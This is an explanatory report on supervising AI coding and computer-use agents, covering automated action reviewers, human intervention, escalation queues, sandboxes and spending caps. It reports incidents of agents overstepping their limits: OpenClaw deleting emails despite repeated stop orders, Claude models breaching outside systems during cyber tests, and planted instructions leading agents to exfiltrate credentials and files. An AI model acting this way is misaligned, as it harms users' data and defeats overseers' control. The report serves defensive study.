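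Anthropic reports finding harm of at least that severity, which the user hadn't explicitly requested, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they could mislead if the safety systems flag manual and auto mode sessions at different rates. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would appear in 63 of the flagged manual sessions and 72 of the flagged auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have more harmful sessions despite its lower percentage. This reversal happens when the systems flag auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones.

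Users also chose their mode, and they may have kept manual approval for dangerous work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each call by hand. Anthropic recommends this practice. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more severe accidents even if manual approval is the better safeguard. But auto mode sessions probably run longer, which gives their agents more opportunities to do harm.

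The grading may also be biased. The grader had to judge how clearly the user had asked for an action, and misjudging this was the classifier's main weakness. If the two models make similar mistakes, the grader will sometimes excuse actions that the classifier wrongly allowed, which would make auto mode look safer than it is. The comparison is still useful evidence that auto mode hasn't led to a surge of serious accidents, but it can't show that auto mode caused the difference.

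The productivity figures have a similar problem. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. The developers who adopted it may already have been heavier users, and the count doesn't measure the quality of the extra work. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, which follows more directly from removing most of the approval requests.

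### Codex Auto-review

Codex has a similar feature, which OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". Codex works inside a sandbox and can do most things there without review. If it needs to act outside the sandbox, for instance to reach a new website or change files elsewhere, a second Codex agent, rather than the user, decides whether to allow it.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of automated review with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox permitted 9,280 of them. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in three. With manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

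In a separate sample of requests that users had approved, the reviewer approved 99.1%. The other 0.9% were false alarms only if the users were right to approve them, and approval fatigue may have led users to approve some requests that the reviewer was right to refuse. The reviewer also refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. Anthropic's figures imply a lower rate of 83%, but for real actions, which may be harder to recognise.

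OpenAI's reviewer, by contrast, receives tool results and the agent's visible messages, though not its hidden reasoning, and can look up missing facts itself. It rates an action's risk separately from how well the user authorised it. Even with better evidence, it can therefore approve a poorly authorised action because it considers the risk moderate. Yang and colleagues found that the Codex reviewer approved 16 of the 30 forbidden actions it had rated as poorly authorised but only moderately risky.

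Codex stops its current turn after the reviewer refuses three actions in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A moving window seems better suited to long sessions than a limit on total refusals, which occasional false alarms will eventually reach. The user can approve a refused action for one retry, but the reviewer may refuse it again.

OpenAI warns that the reviewer evaluates only requests to cross the sandbox boundary, so it provides no protection against harm inside. Trębacz and colleagues add that the reviewer does not safeguard against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, which could make a harmful request look ordinary.

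### Shared mistakes

Claude Code's agent and reviewer are normally both Claude models, and both of Codex's come from OpenAI. If the agent wrongly treats a folder as disposable, a similar model may make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are more alike when the models share a developer, and also when both are accurate.

Even a modest correlation can matter. Suppose an agent would mistake a share $a$ of harmful actions for acceptable ones, and a reviewer would mistake a share $b$. If $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

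$$ab + \rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}.$$

If the agent misjudges $a = 5\%$ of harmful actions and the reviewer misses $b = 17\%$, independent errors would let through 0.85% of harmful actions. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.25 between models judging whether the same claims were true. If the agent's and reviewer's errors had the same correlation, 2.9% of harmful actions would get through, more than three times as many. The reviewer would then miss 58% of the harmful actions the agent misjudged, compared with 17% of all harmful actions.

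Anthropic's 17% arguably already includes some of this effect, because agents really had proposed those 52 actions, so tests on real mistakes deserve more trust than tests on synthetic ones. But the sample is most likely to be missing mistakes that people, the agent and the reviewer all failed to notice.

Another reply is that separating the reviewer from the agent removes a different bias. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate code and computer actions for correctness or risk. The models were more lenient when the work was their own from earlier in the same conversation than when it was given to them in a new one. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve insecure code. Simply telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. Auto mode and Auto-review both use a separate review, which should avoid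 most of this leniency but can't supply knowledge that the agent and the reviewer both lack.

A company could instead use a reviewer model from another developer. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* only partly supports this, since mixing model families made errors less correlated but didn't remove the blind spot the models share.

### Responsibility and evidence

If auto mode approves the deletion of the tax records, nobody at the company makes that decision at the time. The administrator receives no request, and whoever chose the settings may never have heard of the folder. The Gusto engineer in Vorwerck's account accepts responsibility in advance, saying, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." But it is hard to hold people responsible for actions they had no chance to refuse.

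Good records address part of this objection. OpenAI (2026) describes how Codex can log the user's requests, each approval decision and the result, and how administrators can impose rules that users can't override. An investigator could then establish what the user asked for and which settings allowed the action. The company still has to decide who is responsible for the action. This is clearer with manual approval, because a named person clicked "approve", though that person may not have read the request.

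Some companies divide approvals between an automated reviewer and a person. An engineering manager at Garner Health told Vorwerck that he had configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. This keeps a person responsible for actions that can't be taken back, without making anyone approve hundreds of routine ones.

The remaining objection is that most of the favourable evidence comes from the companies selling the products. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he wants more independent confirmation that it resists planted instructions. Anthropic had commissioned an outside test in which none of 720 such attacks succeeded against its models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded with auto mode off, so the test is much stronger evidence about the models than about the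 reviewer.

To its credit, Anthropic published auto mode's 17% miss rate and advises against using it to replace careful human review of high-stakes work. Independent tests by Ji, Yang and their colleagues have since produced much worse results, but they used unusually ambiguous tasks and had no human reviewers judge the same actions. The claim that auto mode is safer than the people it replaces therefore still depends on Anthropic's own comparisons.

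## Supervising agents while they run

When an automated reviewer decides on individual actions, a person can still watch the agent and step in, which is known as having a human on the loop. Unlike an approval gate, this doesn't make the agent wait, so a harmful action may happen before the person learns of it.

### From an action to an intervention

An intervention is the end of a chain of steps. The agent acts, and the harness sends a signal, such as an alert or a new line in a log. The person then has to notice the signal, understand what happened, decide what to do and do it. If the action has a reversibility window of length $\tau$, the person can undo it cheaply only if

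$$t_{\text{signal}} + t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{intervene}} \le \tau.$$

Suppose the storage agent deletes a folder that a second server still holds, and the second server repeats every deletion ten minutes later. The administrator notices the alert four minutes after it arrives, spends three minutes finding out what was in the folder, then takes one minute to decide what to do and another to disconnect the second server. If the harness sends the alert at once, the administrator finishes after nine minutes and can restore the folder. If the harness sends alerts in batches and this one waits two minutes, the administrator finishes after eleven minutes, when the second server has already deleted its copy.

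Saving a minute helps equally at any step, but some steps are easier to shorten. Sending alerts immediately takes a small change to the software. Understanding the problem is harder to speed up, because the administrator may have to read back through the run to learn why the agent deleted the folder.

The chain can also break at any step. Suppose the harness raises an alert for 90% of harmful actions, and the administrator notices 70% of those alerts in time, understands 80% of the ones they notice, and decides correctly on 90% of the ones they understand. The administrator deals correctly with only 45% of the harmful actions, although no single step fails more than 30% of the time.

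A fast agent leaves very little time for any of this. In the September incident, the deletion took 103 seconds. A stop command may take time to work, and it would have saved only the files the agent had not yet deleted when it took effect.

### How people supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides the most detailed figures on supervision in everyday use. It draws on Claude Code sessions, which Anthropic can follow from start to finish, and on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not link the sampled calls into sessions, so it could only examine each one separately.

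In Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

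Anthropic interprets the two increases as a change in how users supervise agents as they gain experience. A newcomer who approves each action has little reason to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in if something goes wrong. Anthropic concludes that regulators should focus on whether people can intervene, and shouldn't require them to approve every action.

The figures fit that explanation, but they also fit others. For example, if a fifth of new users always approve automatically, the rest never do, and the first group is three times as likely to keep using the product for 750 sessions, then automatic approvers will make up 43% of the users who reach that point, without anyone having changed their habits. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. And since Claude Code required manual approval by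 default at the time, some users may have disliked that setting from the start and only changed it later.

The reasons people interrupt agents give a better idea of what this supervision achieves. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 human interruptions and 500,000 completed turns into groups. The table lists the five most common reasons for each.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
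|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To collect diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

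Most of these interruptions are about getting the work done well. Some corrections may have prevented damage, but the study doesn't count harmful actions, so it doesn't show what share of them the interruptions stopped.

An agent can also limit its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. This suggests some ability to recognise uncertainty, though Anthropic warns that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

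Anthropic estimates that 73% of tool calls by its customers' agents had some human involvement and that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, but in 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

The 73% is an upper limit. Claude classified the calls, and when Anthropic checked the classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no person was involved, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. A call could also count as involving a person even if nobody had approved it. However, a customer may have people review the agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

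Only 0.8% of the calls, about 8,000 in the sample, appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Irreversible calls are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, so many agents make none and a few make a lot. If they were spread evenly, an agent making 100 calls would have a 55% chance of making at least one. Mistakes in the other 99.2% of calls can be reversed only if somebody notices them in time.

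The study covers one company's models from late 2025 to early 2026, and nearly half of the customers' calls were for software engineering, where people can test the result before using it. Long jobs with many calls count for more than short ones. Some of the riskiest calls were probably security tests, and Anthropic can't tell a simulated data theft from a real one. The Claude Code figures also date from before automated review became the default, which removed most of the approvals new users had been giving.

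### Task length and running time

Claude Code usually worked for much shorter periods than its models' test results might suggest. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Even the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, was just over 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in late September 2025.

Anthropic compares these times with an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. Newer models probably have longer horizons, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI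 R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that public models were improving quickly at work relevant to AI research and that their abilities were becoming harder to measure.

The five hours therefore measure the amount of skilled human work in a task. The agent may finish much faster, so an agent with a five-hour horizon doesn't necessarily run for five hours, or even one. Anthropic's 45 minutes measure elapsed time, and the count restarts whenever the agent stops to ask a question. METR also tests models without human interaction or real consequences, while Claude Code's users interrupt and change their minds.

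Anthropic accepts that the measures aren't directly comparable, but takes them as a sign that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It also cites evidence that, among its own employees, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025 while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

The time horizon only weakly supports that conclusion, because a model fails half the tasks at its horizon. Whether someone should supervise those tasks depends on what happens when the model fails, which the horizon doesn't measure. The horizons are also imprecise. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the variation between the human testers would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a five-hour horizon anywhere from about 2 to 11.5 hours.

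Ordinary work may also be harder than the tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from METR's measure with data on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. METR's own results were worse for tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

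Neither measure shows how many consequential actions an agent takes per minute, which would be more useful to a supervisor because it determines how much can go wrong while the supervisor is still reading.

### When and why people step in

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people as each completed 20 tasks with a web-browsing agent they could pause or override at any step. Ten tasks were the same for everyone, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for under \$2,000, and participants chose the other ten. On average, people took 1.6 of the 8.7 steps themselves in the set tasks and 0.9 of the 7.0 steps in the tasks they chose.

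Participants often stepped in because the agent had made a mistake, such as choosing a location filter before it had finished searching for the product, or was repeating an action that didn't work. They also stepped in when the agent was doing something they didn't want. Some hadn't thought to name a brand of toothpaste until they saw the agent choosing one. Participants also took over when a page was too awkward for the agent, or to prevent a mistake they couldn't undo, especially in tasks they had already had to repeat.

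The toothpaste case is a problem for any system that relies on complete instructions, because people sometimes discover what they want only by watching the agent do something else. If they supervise the agent while it runs, they can add limits that nobody thought to state beforehand.

Guo and colleagues also found that people supervised in very different ways. Some rarely intervened. Some stepped in late and finished the task themselves, while others kept taking control and handing it back. Another group intervened earlier and briefly, then nearly always let the agent continue. The study had only 20 participants, so the exact groups are uncertain, but a product that assumes one style of supervision will suit some people badly.

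If a model could predict when a person would want to step in, the agent could pause at those moments and otherwise leave the person alone. Guo and colleagues trained models to do this and tested them on 251 steps, about one in seven of which involved an intervention. Their best model classified 85.3% of the steps correctly, the same as a program that never predicts an intervention. On F1, which measures from 0 to 1 how well a model finds interventions without raising false alarms, it scored 0.302, compared with 0.257 for a program that predicts an intervention at every step.

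Even so, sixteen participants gave an agent that used such predictions ratings 36.8% higher on average than the original agent had received. Twelve of them had never used the original, so the comparison is mostly between different people. A better predictor would still be a flawed safeguard, because it learns from when people intervened. If people regularly overlook a certain kind of mistake, it will learn that the agent can continue.

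A person may also watch an agent closely and still miss something. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied agents on web pages with 16 kinds of manipulative design. One page made consent to personalised advertising look like a condition of subscribing to a creator, and an agent based on GPT-4o consented without asking its user. Agents avoided more of the tricks when people could watch them, override them and let them resume. But supervising also increased people's mental load and narrowed their attention, so they still fell for some. For example, a supervisor checking that the agent presses the right button may not notice a box that was already ticked.

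### Escalations as a queue

A person who supervises busy agents may receive the next request before finishing the last one. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a proposed design for enforcing rules while an agent runs, treats escalations as customers waiting in a queue. Requests arrive at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, and one reviewer can handle $\mu$ per hour on average, with handling times that also vary at random. The average wait before the reviewer starts on a request is

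$$W = \frac{\lambda}{\mu(\mu-\lambda)}.$$

The table applies this to a reviewer who can handle 30 requests an hour, or one every two minutes. The last column includes the handling time and assumes that the reviewer takes requests in order.

| Requests per hour | Share of time busy | Average wait | Not answered within 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 40% | 1.3 minutes | 5% |
| 24 | 80% | 8 minutes | 37% |
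| 29 | 97% | 58 minutes | 85% |

When requests rise by about a fifth, from 24 to 29 an hour, the average wait becomes seven times as long because backlogs clear more slowly. At 24 an hour, the reviewer has time for six extra requests, so a backlog of ten takes about an hour and 40 minutes to clear. At 29, the reviewer has time for only one extra, and the same backlog takes ten hours.

With a ten-minute reversibility window, 29 requests an hour are too many. Even 24 an hour is too many, because the average request waits eight minutes and takes two more to handle, which uses up the whole window, and more than a third of requests take longer. To answer 95% of requests in time, the reviewer can accept only about 12 an hour and must be free more than half the time. If a manager sees that as idle time and assigns the reviewer more agents, fewer requests will be answered in time.

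If a second reviewer shares the queue of 29 requests an hour, the average wait falls from 58 minutes to about 37 seconds.

Besanson concludes that a company can't set its escalation rules separately from its staffing, because a rule that sends more actions to a person makes every action in the queue wait longer. The restaurant-booking company OpenTable can change the escalation thresholds of its AI customer-service agents when staff are short (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026, *When Should AI Agents Ask?*). This keeps the queue moving, but the agents then decide more cases alone when people are least able to check them.

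Real queues may be worse than the formula predicts. When a service fails, all the agents that depend on it may need help, so their requests arrive together. The formula also treats every answer as equally good, but reviewers tire and may rush their answers as the queue grows.

In Besanson's design, an escalation that nobody can answer within the reversibility window counts as refused. For example, a purchasing agent must escalate any order of €50,000 or more, and the harness holds the order for up to 600 seconds so that a manager can approve, refuse or change it. If the manager changes it, the harness checks the new version against the rules again. Besanson argues that approving unanswered escalations would make the requirement for human oversight meaningless whenever reviewers were busy.

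The rule also shortens the queue, because expired requests leave it. Under the same assumptions, at 29 requests an hour, 82% would wait more than ten minutes for the reviewer to start on them without the rule, while only 13% would expire if the limit were ten minutes. At 24 an hour, the figures are 29% and 8%. The company loses some work this way, since most expired requests were presumably harmless. It can lose more than a single action, because in Besanson's procedure the agent can make a new plan after a refusal, but an expired request ends the run.

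Refusal by default works only for actions the harness has held back. If the agent has already acted and the harness escalates because the result looks wrong, refusing the action has no effect unless the harness can reverse it.

### Several agents and one person

Some requests in a queue may be unnecessary because the agent could have found the answer itself. Wang, Liu and Wang study how several agents should share one person's attention when each agent lacks a piece of information. For example, an agent may need to know how long the company keeps invoices, and the answer could be in an old email or known only to the administrator.

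The model divides time into equal periods. In each period, an agent that needs an answer can search the records for it or do work that doesn't depend on it. The agent can also submit a question to a person and keep working or searching while the question is pending. If it finds the answer first, it withdraws the question. In each period, the person is available with probability $a$ and answers at most one question. The aim is to minimise the total penalty for delays, searches, notifications and answers.

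Let $p$ be the chance that the answer is in the records and $\alpha$ the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After $k$ failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

$$q(k) = \frac{p\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1-p+p\,(1-\alpha)^k}.$$

Each failure makes it less likely that the records hold the answer. An agent with no other work left should therefore ask after a certain number of failed searches. Once its question is waiting and the person is away, it should search again only if

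$$q(k)\left(\eta + \frac{w}{a}\right) > c,$$

where $c$ is the cost of a search, $\eta$ the cost of the person's time to answer and $w$ the cost of one period's delay. The left side is the chance that the search succeeds multiplied by what success would save.

Suppose $p = 0.6$, $\alpha = 0.5$, $a = 0.5$, $c = 0.1$ and $\eta = w = 1$. The first search has a 30% chance of success, but after four failures the next search has only a 4% chance. An agent waiting for an answer should stop searching after five failures. If the cost of notifying the person is 1, the agent should ask at once and search while it waits. If the cost is 3, it should ask after one failed search, and if the cost is 8, after three.

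An agent with other work may need to ask sooner than an equally uncertain agent with none, because it can do that work while it waits for an answer, whereas searching for the answer would take time away from it. The rule for a single action, which compares the risk of acting with the drawbacks of asking, doesn't account for this. A company that judges its agents by how rarely they ask could therefore penalise the ones that use its time best.

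Wang, Liu and Wang prove that when several agents have questions, no method of scoring each task separately always identifies the best one to answer next. A natural score would combine a question's urgency with how likely the agent is to find the answer itself. In their example, each period of delay adds a penalty of 4 for task A, 1 for B and 0.5 for C. The records have a 75% chance of holding the answer for A, 10% for B and zero for C. The table gives the expected total penalty for each choice.

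| Tasks waiting | Answer A first | Answer B first | Answer C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | – |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

When only tasks A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first, because it is urgent, while B's agent searches for an answer. If task C is added, it is better to answer B first, even though A and B haven't changed. A's agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime, which leaves the person free for C. If the person answers A first, B and C will probably both still be waiting. Any score that ranks A and B in the same order in both cases will therefore get one case wrong.

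Calculating the best choice for many tasks takes too long, so Wang, Liu and Wang propose an approximation. A central program calculates the cost of each task as if it had the person to itself. For each pair of tasks, it then adds the extra cost of sharing:

$$\Delta_{ij} = V_{ij} - V_i - V_j,$$

where $V_i$ is the lowest expected cost of task $i$ alone and $V_{ij}$ that of the two tasks together. Suppose two agents can only wait for the person, who is available half the time, and delays cost 4 and 1 per period. The person should answer the expensive one first. The other then waits two extra periods on average, so sharing costs 2.

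In tests on 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the method's cost was on average 0.07% above the lowest possible. Its cost was 18% lower than that of always asking about the most urgent task first, 29% lower than that of searching once and then asking, and 31% lower than that of asking in random order.

Most of that saving didn't require coordination between the agents. A policy that weighed searching against asking for each task, but ignored the cost of sharing the person, cost only 1.24% more than the minimum. Coordination matters more as the number of agents grows. With 48 tasks, a policy that included the cost of sharing saved 12% compared with one that ignored it.

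Wang, Liu and Wang also had agents based on GPT-6.1-Sol choose suppliers in sets of four purchases. When searches were expensive, coordination saved 11% on average if the person was available a quarter of the time, and nothing if the person was always available. The 11% saving varied widely between the ten sets, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points.

The agents made no mistakes in these tests, and the scripted person always gave the right answer. In the model, an agent also can't make a reasonable assumption and correct the work later. The model requires estimates of how often searches succeed and how often the person is available, and in the worst simulated case, underestimating availability led to costs about 10% above the minimum. People also tend to check in, answer several questions and leave again, so agents would do better to have their questions ready when the person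 arrives, an option the model doesn't include.

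## Limits and stop mechanisms outside the agent

No supervisor can react in time to an agent that deletes 470 files a second, so some limits have to work without anyone watching. The harness, the operating system and the services an agent uses can all enforce them. People also need a way to stop the agent even if the model doesn't read or obey a message telling it to stop.

### When a rule exists only as text

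In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked the agent OpenClaw to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to", according to her post, which Willison reproduced. The same approach had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the harness replaces older parts of a conversation with a summary because a model can take in only so much text at once. Yue said the agent lost her instruction during compaction.

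The agent then started deleting emails. Yue asked from her phone what it was doing, and over the next three minutes sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, including one meant to delete every email older than 15 February that wasn't on a list to keep. Yue ran to the computer. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her as saying that she couldn't stop the agent "until I killed all the processes on the host". The incident record in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

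Yue's instruction and her orders to stop seem to have failed because both were only text for the model to read. Version 2026.2.24 of OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that make the harness end a run, which suggests that the harness had been passing her messages to the model like any others. OpenClaw's *FAQ* now lists all three of her orders among these phrases. But a phrase works only if it is the whole message, so "stop, that's the wrong inbox" would presumably still go to the model, which by default receives it only at its next step.

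Compaction may not be the full explanation. Yue had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but she said she may have missed something, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

A harness can protect a rule from compaction by reloading it from its original source, as Joshi recommends, but the model still has to follow the rule. Many products let users write rules in a file that the agent reads, which Wang and colleagues consider no better than asking the agent to promise to behave. Yue needed only suggestions, so she could have given the agent a login that could read emails but not delete them, a limit that would have survived compaction.

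Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* draws the same distinction between defences in the model, which only make harmful actions less likely, and limits in its surroundings, which can make them impossible. On one benchmark, planted instructions succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5–6% of cases after 100 attempts that adapted to earlier failures. In an internal exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a prompt that told it to send login details outside the company. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repeats. Its defences are meant to catch actions the user didn't want, and here the user gave the instruction. A block on outside connections would have stopped the transfer whoever gave the instruction.

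### Least privilege and short-lived credentials

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. If the agent attempts anything else, the call returns an error and changes nothing. For example, Claude Cowork can open a folder in a mode that lets the agent read and write files but not delete them. The storage agent could sort files in that mode until the administrator was ready to approve deletions. It may still be able to overwrite a file's contents, however.

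Wang and colleagues found limits of this general kind in 16 of 21 products, but people often set them too loosely. Wang and colleagues trace the deletion of a live database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025 to settings that let the agent change live systems during development work. Permissions are also too coarse for some jobs. If the storage agent needs to delete duplicates from the finance folder, the same permission may let it delete the tax records stored there.

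Credentials are the passwords, keys or tokens that prove to a service that an agent may act. A short-lived credential stops working after a set time, or earlier if someone revokes it. Short lifetimes mainly limit the damage from theft. If a thief copies an eight-hour token at a random moment, it remains useful for four hours on average, compared with seven and a half minutes for a fifteen-minute token. Expiry does little to stop a fast mistake such as the September deletion, which took 103 seconds. It can also interrupt a legitimate job halfway, and a harness that automatically renews credentials removes much of the protection.

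A safer arrangement keeps the most powerful credentials away from the agent. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the agent in the web version of Claude Code has a restricted credential that works only with a separate program called a proxy. The proxy checks each request, for instance to confirm that the agent is changing the right branch of a code repository, and only then adds the real credential.

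### Sandboxes

The operating system can confine an agent to certain folders and network addresses. Claude Code's sandbox applies these limits to each command and to every script and program the command starts. This largely solves the problem of a short command that does far more than its text suggests. Anthropic explains that the file and network limits depend on each other. An agent with free network access could send private files elsewhere, and one with free access to the computer's files could find a way around the network limits.

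Anthropic attributes an 84% fall in permission prompts in its internal use to sandboxing. That figure doesn't show whether accidents became rarer. A sandboxed agent can still ruin anything in the folders it has permission to change.

When an agent tries to cross the boundary, the sandbox blocks it and Claude Code asks the user whether to make an exception, which a tired user may approve. The original version of Claude Cowork avoided this by running the agent in a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), and no program outside the machine could grant exceptions.

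Sandboxes can also fail if they check the wrong thing. A link inside a permitted folder may point to a file outside it, so the sandbox must check where the link leads before allowing access. If the September agent had run in a sandbox that did this, and the developer's working files had been outside the permitted folders, the deletions would have failed. Claude Cowork's network filter had to allow connections to Anthropic's own service. Planted instructions led the agent to upload a user's files through that service to a stranger's account, and the filter allowed it because it checked only the destination, not whose account would receive the files.

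Isolating an agent can also hide its activity from security staff. The security software on a company's computers couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine that contained Cowork. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring.

### Testing the boundary

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environments connected.

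Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the environments, knew about the connection. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two. The earliest incident dated from January, but Anthropic didn't start looking until July, after OpenAI disclosed a similar case. It searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, and in August it found a fourth among records the search had missed. The two affected organisations Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything either.

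Anthropic had switched off the usual cybersecurity safeguards to measure what the models could do, which made the environment's isolation especially important. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic concedes that it had largely relied on this single layer of defence.

The false statement in the prompt may have made things worse by giving the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic initially blamed mainly the test setup. By September it also blamed the models for tending to explain away evidence that the systems were real and for pursuing their task recklessly. One model stopped when it realised its target was real, but when Anthropic reran that model from earlier points in the record, it usually continued. Anthropic still believes working isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

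Anthropic now asks its partners to verify that the model is isolated before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. During the evaluation, a monitor should end any run that goes out of bounds and alert a person. The statement "You do not have internet access" becomes false if the isolation fails, so prompts should instead say "You should not access the internet", which still applies.

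An administrator could test the storage agent's limits in a similar way, by using the agent's own credentials to try to delete a dummy file from a protected folder. The administrator should repeat the test whenever the settings change. The test covers only the routes the administrator thought to try, and in the OpenAI case the models escaped through a flaw nobody knew about.

### Spending and rate caps

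A cap on total spending or deletions takes effect when a running count reaches the limit. The harness refuses further actions, but the earlier ones stand. A rate cap limits how much an agent can do in a given time, which gives a supervisor longer to react. If it allows an initial burst of $b$ deletions and then $r$ per minute, an agent that someone stops after $t$ minutes can have deleted at most

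$$N = b + rt.$$

With a burst of 100 deletions, a rate of 60 per minute and five minutes to react, the possible loss is 400 files. But the September job legitimately required about 7,300 deletions, which would have taken two hours at that rate. Raising the rate to 600 per minute would cut the job to 12 minutes but also raise the possible loss to 3,100 files.

A total cap of 8,000 deletions would have let the job finish while sparing at least 40,000 of the 48,218 working files, even with nobody watching. The harness would have had to count files rather than tool calls, because a single call can delete thousands.

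A cap can also fail when several agents share it. Suppose sub-agents (agents that another agent has started) have spent \$90 of a \$100 budget. If five of them check the balance at the same moment, each sees \$10 left and may spend it, bringing the total to \$140. The harness can prevent this by reserving the money before each purchase. Joshi describes a simpler failure, in which some paths through the harness's code skip the step counter, so the agent never reaches its limit.

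### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, had a limit that could have stopped its disastrous trading on 1 August 2012 almost at once, but nobody had connected it to the trading system. The trading system was conventional software with no AI model. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes the incident.

Knight had updated the software on seven of eight servers. The eighth still contained old code, which the new orders accidentally switched on. This code no longer detected when it had completed an order, so it kept trading. In response to 212 customer orders, it made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with \$3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold \$3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It eventually lost more than \$460 million.

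The account that collected these unwanted positions had a limit of \$2 million. If the positions built up evenly, they passed that limit in less than a second. But exceeding it didn't block any orders, and the monitoring tool didn't display the limit or send alerts. Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened. Nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff didn't generally read them.

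Knight had no procedure for such an emergency, so its technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code on those too. The SEC concluded that the technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Knight agreed to pay \$12 million to settle the case (SEC, 2013).

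### Circuit breakers

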